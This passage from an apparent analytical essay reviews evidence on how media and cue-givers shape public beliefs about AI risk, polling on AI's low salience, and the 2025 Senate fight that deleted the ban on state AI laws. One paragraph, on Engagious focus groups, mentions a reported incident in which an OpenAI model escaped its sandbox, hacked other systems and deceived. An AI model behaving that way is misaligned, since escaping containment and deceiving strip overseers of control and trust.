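Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted for the number of tests, because about three would look significant at the 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. Only the +0.18 remained significant. The −0.42, the one result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger repeat gave a small change in the other direction. Overall, people rated present harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they read.

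This is strong evidence that extinction headlines don't make readers care less about discrimination or misinformation. It doesn't settle the larger dispute, because critics worry mainly about scarce resources such as newspaper space, legislators' time and research money, whereas a survey respondent can rate both dangers as severe. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

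The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Extinction warnings could raise concern about extinction without changing other concerns, and still be the least effective way to get someone to write to a senator. An experiment could test this by comparing what people do after reading about extinction, jobs or nothing. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their early outcomes, but their article focuses on beliefs. There is currently little evidence that extinction warnings hurt. It is plausible that they motivate people less than talk of jobs or children, but the evidence for this comes from people's preferences.

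Two pieces of evidence from 2026 are more dramatic but much weaker. In March, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that attendees' average estimate of the risk, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median appears to rise much more, from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose between wide ranges, and the middle respondent moved up one range. Most respondents (61%) didn't change their answer.

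About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 completed both surveys. They had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title and already thought the risk far higher than most AI researchers do. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey. Those who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show much.

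Counterarguments can also lower people's estimates of AI risk. When AI Impacts listed objections under each argument for AI risk, 21 of 40 people (53%) lowered their estimates, 7 (18%) raised them and 12 (30%) didn't change them. Without the objections, 15% lowered their estimates and 20% raised them. These results warrant caution because respondents rated a dummy argument the third most compelling of eleven. It claimed that AI threatens humanity because it might contribute a lot to music production.

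In the summer, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to signal their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the firm, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants, most of whom had never heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

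This suggests the two camps could agree that a concrete event makes an abstract danger easier to believe. But the firm doesn't report how many people took part, and it didn't randomly assign them to the two scripts. It also changed other things between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Engagious also found that people supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so persuading them about extinction may matter less than either camp assumes.

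Focus groups are more useful for finding messages worth testing. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a project that used them this way, along with short interviews and survey experiments on a national sample. The project involved 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024.

### Time, attention and accuracy

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the message. Even in the field experiment with creators, where participants watched videos for months, the differences in opinion soon shrank, so the effect of reading five headlines may disappear within days.

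Small effects could also build up through repetition. If one article that describes AI in human-like terms changed a reader's views by 0.02 SD, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change, many times more than Hou and colleagues had. Somebody who reads several such articles a week might hold quite different views after a few years, or each change might fade before the next article arrives, and a single-session experiment can't show which happens.

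Participants also read more attentively than real audiences do. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded those who failed the reading test, and the Weibo experiment kept each post on screen for 40 seconds. If only one in ten followers reads a post, the average effect on all followers is a tenth of what the experiment found. Those who do read it may have sought it out because they already agreed.

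Even a large and lasting effect might leave people worse informed. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read the favourable text ended up about 50 points away from those who read the critical one, although the AI systems were the same for both groups. At least one text therefore made its readers' beliefs less accurate on average, even if every sentence in it was true. It was the critical text if the truth lies above the control group's average, and the favourable text if the truth lies below it.

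To measure accuracy, researchers would need questions with known answers, such as whether AI can currently do a given task. The 16-question quiz in the Future of Life Institute's poll would be a start, though somebody would have to update the answers every few months. In the invented example below, people estimate the probability that AI can do each of ten tasks, five of which it can do. The error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't.

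| | Average estimate, tasks AI can do | Average estimate, tasks AI can't do | Average estimate, all tasks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.16 |
| After an enthusiastic message | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.25 |
| After an informative message | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.04 |

In an experiment that measured only how capable people think AI is in general, the enthusiastic message would appear to have a 30-point effect and the informative one no effect.

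## From public belief to democratic oversight

Giving listeners an accurate idea of what AI can and can't do won't change any law until enough of them care about AI to let it affect their votes, candidates and legislators notice, and organised groups turn a general worry into a specific demand, such as deleting a clause from a bill. Mistaken beliefs spread by an intermediary can lead to a law through the same steps just as easily.

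### Worried voters with other priorities

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and AI's salience is low. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (about 2 of the 27 points) named it as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general.

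Some respondents may have called extinction likely without much thought, since their survey answer has no consequences for them. Others may believe it but think it is decades away, or know of no candidate who would do anything about it. The poll can't separate these explanations. If such a candidate appeared, voters who had lacked one could change their votes right away, while those who answered without much thought probably wouldn't.

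Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls didn't show how much overturning Roe v. Wade, which protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. The pollsters noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which they consider the most exposed to AI. That fits Jain's view, but a single poll can't show opinions changing over time.

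People can have opinions about an issue without voting on it. In a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, although 59% said they understood the basics. Daily users scored 49%, and 82% of them said they understood the basics. A legislator reading these results has little to fear from ignoring AI and considerable freedom to decide what strict regulation should mean.

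### Why candidates have held back

Politicians often take up worries that their rivals have neglected, yet in 2024 most of them left AI alone. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, looked for the reason in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, just before that year's American election. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician:

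- an optimistic one, which predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation;
- a pessimistic one, which predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers;
- a balanced one, which called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table gives the differences from that group in percentage points.

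| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimists became more likely to mention job losses after reading the pessimistic or balanced statement, and pessimists became less likely to do so after reading the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues argue that populist parties have little to gain from an issue on which voters move towards the middle, and that all parties struggle to choose a side when nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be.

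This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but the pessimistic statement, the kind a campaigner against AI would use, didn't reduce it. Each statement also promised that the politician would act, so some readers may have thought a petition unnecessary. The researchers conclude that the statements didn't increase demand for redistribution, but their results show a small increase after all three.

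Participants' stated willingness to sign a petition was a poor guide to whether they signed one. About 43% of the whole sample said they would, and around 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences.

Rutgers found that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Because the parties broadly agree on regulating AI, candidates have little reason to make it an election issue.

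### Following someone who knows

Voters know little about most of the things they vote on. The main argument in favour of intermediaries is that voters can manage without this knowledge by following a group that understands the question, provided they know what that group wants.

The classic evidence comes from California, where voters in 1988 faced five complicated, competing ballot measures on car insurance reform, none of them tied to a political party. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaign. A driver who didn't understand the measures could still reason that insurers knew which ones would cost them money, and that people who wanted cheaper cover should probably vote against the insurers' position.

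Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters to see whether this worked. He tested how much they knew about the measures and whether they knew the industry's position on them. The table shows how far each group's voting differed from that of voters who knew both, in percentage points across the five measures. The last column scores the same answers about the measures more strictly.

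| What voters knew | Difference, Lupia's scoring | Difference, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The insurers' position, but little about the measures | 0 to 2 | 3 to 8 |
| A lot about the measures, but not the insurers' position | 6 to 26 | 8 to 29 |
| Little about either | 8 to 49 | 11 to 36 |

Voters who knew little beyond where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like the best-informed voters. This was partly because the scoring gave people credit for leaving wrong options blank. Somebody who skipped every question could earn 13 points, and 10 was enough to count as well informed. Stricter scoring, which counts only the options people chose and deducts points for wrong ones, shows larger gaps but the same pattern. Lupia also assumed, without testing it, that the best-informed voters had voted for what they wanted.

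The shortcut worked because the insurers understood the measures, everyone could guess what the insurers wanted, and many voters knew which side they had taken. Some questions about AI are similar. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all backed a 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws, according to the blog post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. Voters who wanted tighter control of those companies could guess that they should oppose the proposal without reading it.

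The shortcut is much less reliable for questions about what AI can do or how dangerous it is. A pastor or podcaster who gives the cue may know no more than the listener. The heads of AI companies know more, but their motives for warning people are much harder to judge than an insurer's.

Cue-givers who look independent may also rely on the same source. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump who hosts the podcast *War Room*, is one of the best-known critics of AI companies on the American right. But in Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), he cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman to support his warning of an imminent "Big Bang" in AI. A listener might be impressed that the industry and a prominent critic agree, but Bannon is only repeating the industry's forecast, so his agreement adds no evidence.

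Hidden interests can also mislead voters. In 1988 the insurance industry funded organisations that appeared to be on the side of consumers. The unlabelled posts by paid influencers on X create the same problem in the debate about AI, because a voter who mistakes an industry message for an independent opinion would be better off with no cue at all.

### Values as well as facts

A common reply is that democratic oversight depends on values, which nobody needs technical training to have. When Rutgers asked people about five kinds of decision, including who gets a job, a loan or parole, fewer than one in ten would give AI the final say, and roughly half didn't want it involved at all. As with the pastors' concerns, more reliable AI would address some of these objections, but people don't need to know anything about software to believe that a human should be accountable for keeping a prisoner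 locked up.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because most laws also require judgments about facts. Two people who care equally about human survival and about curing diseases will want very different rules if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 30%.

People who dominate the public discussion of AI may also have different priorities from their audience. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, collected the hopes and fears that 100 prominent figures had expressed in interviews for *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI. They then asked 330 US adults to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and to choose, from pairs of these hopes and fears, which one they wished society had spent money on. The votes produced a ranking of 40 items, which the researchers used to score groups of prominent figures:

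misalignment = sum of (mentions × position) / sum of mentions

An item's position runs from 0 at the top of the public's list to 1 at the bottom. If a group of figures mentioned the public's top item three times and an item four-fifths of the way down once, the group's score would be (3 × 0 + 1 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.2. A score of 0.5 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The public put protecting human rights first, scientific breakthroughs second and keeping AI under human oversight third. Preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth, and avoiding delays to AI from strict regulation came last. Academics, non-billionaires and people under 38 were closer to the public than billionaires and older figures were.

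These results are a rough guide at best. Participants had to read the views of at least five of the prominent figures before voting, which could have influenced their choices. They ranked preventing violent uses of AI fifth but preventing its use to develop new pathogens 34th, so they may have been responding to familiar phrases. Moreira and colleagues suggest that prominent figures emphasise regulation to distract from making money, but they could not test motives, and the public itself ranked strict guardrails fourth. The paper also contradicts itself on whether men or women were more hopeful.

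Surveys show more clearly whom people want to decide. In the May 2026 Morning Consult poll for the Washington AI Network, 54% of respondents had a lot of or some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Asked whose judgment on regulation they would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the head of an AI company and 40% weren't sure.

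Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, more people preferred company heads to Congress (44% to 34%). Using AI may give people more confidence in the companies, or people who already had confidence may use it more. Either way, a podcaster whose audience is mostly heavy users is talking to people with unusual views about who should be in charge. The 40% who weren't sure are probably the easiest for an intermediary to influence.

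### How the ban on state AI laws fell

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulate AI. The ban attracted little attention until after the vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said she hadn't known about it when she voted for the bill, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

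The ban was the top priority for large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was its main champion in the Senate. Supporters argued that companies couldn't cope with 50 different sets of rules and that state regulation would help China win the AI race.

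The opposition included people who agreed on little else:

| Who | Main argument | What they were in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | The ban would cancel laws protecting children and consumers | A lot, because they had passed and enforced those laws |
| Religious leaders | Communities should help decide how AI affects work, truth and human dignity | As much as anyone, since this is mostly a moral argument |
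| Bannon and his guests | The ban was an "amnesty" for technology monopolies | Who would gain from it, but less about AI itself |
| Greene | Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years | Enough, since the argument rests on uncertainty |

State officials had the most detailed case against the ban. A group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, signed a letter opposing it, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now* gives the full tally). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the ban would undo a child-protection law the legislature had just passed, and that the legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Her evidence was about Texas law,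 which she knew well, and she didn't need to predict how AI would develop.

Religious leaders relied mainly on moral arguments. The Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), whose signatories included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, an imam at Duke University and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, wrote to congressional leaders on 23 June. The coalition described AI as a tool that people should use wisely and supported strong federal rules, as long as states could still add their own, but did not mention superintelligence. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence* included a link for writing to Congress. The US Catholic bishops also wrote to Congress about AI, nearly a year before the Pope's encyclical, and admitted that they were "not technical experts", according to Catholic News Agency.

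Not every religious critic thought of AI as a tool. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and calls himself a heterodox Christian, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things a person could do. People who see AI as a useful tool and people who see it as a false god could both ask a senator to delete the same clause. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee emphasized the variety of objections in a release titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

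Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the chaotic final days. On Sunday 29 June, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who opposed the ban. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. That night LawAI, a group of legal researchers, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. By late Monday she had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the clause. Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

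The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself endorsed the deletion once he saw he would lose, and others may have done the same. The outcome depended on a few Republican senators, and it might have been different if Blackburn had kept to the compromise.

Several groups can claim to have persuaded her. The Associated Press's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* treats the result as proof of the influence of conservatives who distrust large technology companies. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times after he and Bannon spent hours attacking the ban on air. Nobody else seems to have counted these contacts, and Davis has an obvious interest in claiming credit.

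Transformer gives more credit to AI safety campaign groups, but argues that child protection was decisive. Blackburn had accepted a ban that she thought exempted child safety, and withdrew her support when the exemption looked doubtful. The newsletter's editor bet that a ban covering only laws against extreme AI risks would have passed. Transformer's account fits the timing better than the others do. However, the legal analysis and the phone calls reached Blackburn's office within about a day of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

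If Davis's count is right, his callers amounted to fewer than one in 50,000 registered voters. Low public salience therefore didn't prevent a law from changing, because a small number of people cared a lot and knew exactly what to ask for. Industry can use the same method with more money. The claim that probably mattered most at the end was about what a few lines of legal text would do, which a lawyer can check in an evening, rather than about AI's abilities.

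Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* describes a letter from 43 religious leaders opposing the attempt. The Washington Stand reported that it failed despite Trump's public support. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order telling his administration to list state AI rules for the attorney general to challenge, and states with such rules could lose broadband funding.

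The coalition also did worse when it wanted the government to act. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and approval of powerful AI models before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Later that week Trump pulled out of signing a planned executive order on AI that many in Washington had considered certain (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). Deleting a clause only required enough senators to object to it, for whatever reason. Supporters of a new rule have to agree on what it should say, which would bring out many of their differences about AI.

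### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for this, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress, and it hasn't become law.

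Cappelletti's story for the Associated Press says that the bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" it across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The story leaves out "match", but AI already matches people at a great many tasks, so the sponsors' wording might apply to systems that people use today. A voter who had read only the news story could support the ban believing that it affected only future AI.

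Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support is more informative than a politician's because they are better informed than most cue-givers and spoke against their employers' commercial interest. But most of the companies' thousands of employees did not endorse the bill.

### Remedies and their evidence

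Public deliberation gives a group of ordinary citizens balanced information and time to question experts, then asks for their views. It could remove some of the weaknesses of ordinary polls, in which people answer questions about AI that they may never have considered. Moreira and colleagues mention two examples. Taiwan held a national deliberation on deepfakes using an online platform from Stanford University, and another project collected preferences about how a chatbot should behave using Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements.

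Both show that ordinary people can discuss rules for AI, but not that they produced better results than a legislature would have, or that people outside the process changed their minds. The better evidence is from general politics. In 2019 Stanford researchers gathered more than 500 American voters for a weekend of discussion and compared them with a control group. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. That is encouraging, but people can agree more without being more accurate. In a similar exercise on AI, much would depend on who wrote the briefing materials and how recently.

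Lupia's voters could learn from someone who knew the facts and had no hidden stake in them. AI's audiences often lack such a source, and independent evaluators could provide one. METR's disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report shows that outsiders can catch an understatement, although METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the private version. Most Americans say they trust independent scientists, so evaluators should have an audience. There is no good evidence yet that their findings reach that audience or correct its beliefs. An evaluator's careful verdict could easily get lost on the way, as most caveats did in the British press-release trial.

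Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could show people a company's claim about a new model, show half of them an evaluator's verdict as well, and then ask everyone questions with known answers about what the model can do. They should also try a version in which a podcaster relays the verdict, because few people will read it themselves.

Official scientific assessments are the most developed of the three remedies. The main one is the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments back. It sets out where experts disagree, so it is useful to a journalist who has been relying on one guest. But it is long and written mainly for policymakers. Its climate equivalent is a warning, since Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues (2016) found the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers very hard to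 read, much harder than newspaper coverage of the same reports.

The 27-country climate experiment is another reason for modest expectations, since hearing about the scientific consensus did little to change people's own beliefs. A short public list of what AI can currently do, with each entry dated, might help intermediaries more than a long report. A county board member could check it in five minutes before voting on whether to buy a system that reads scans.
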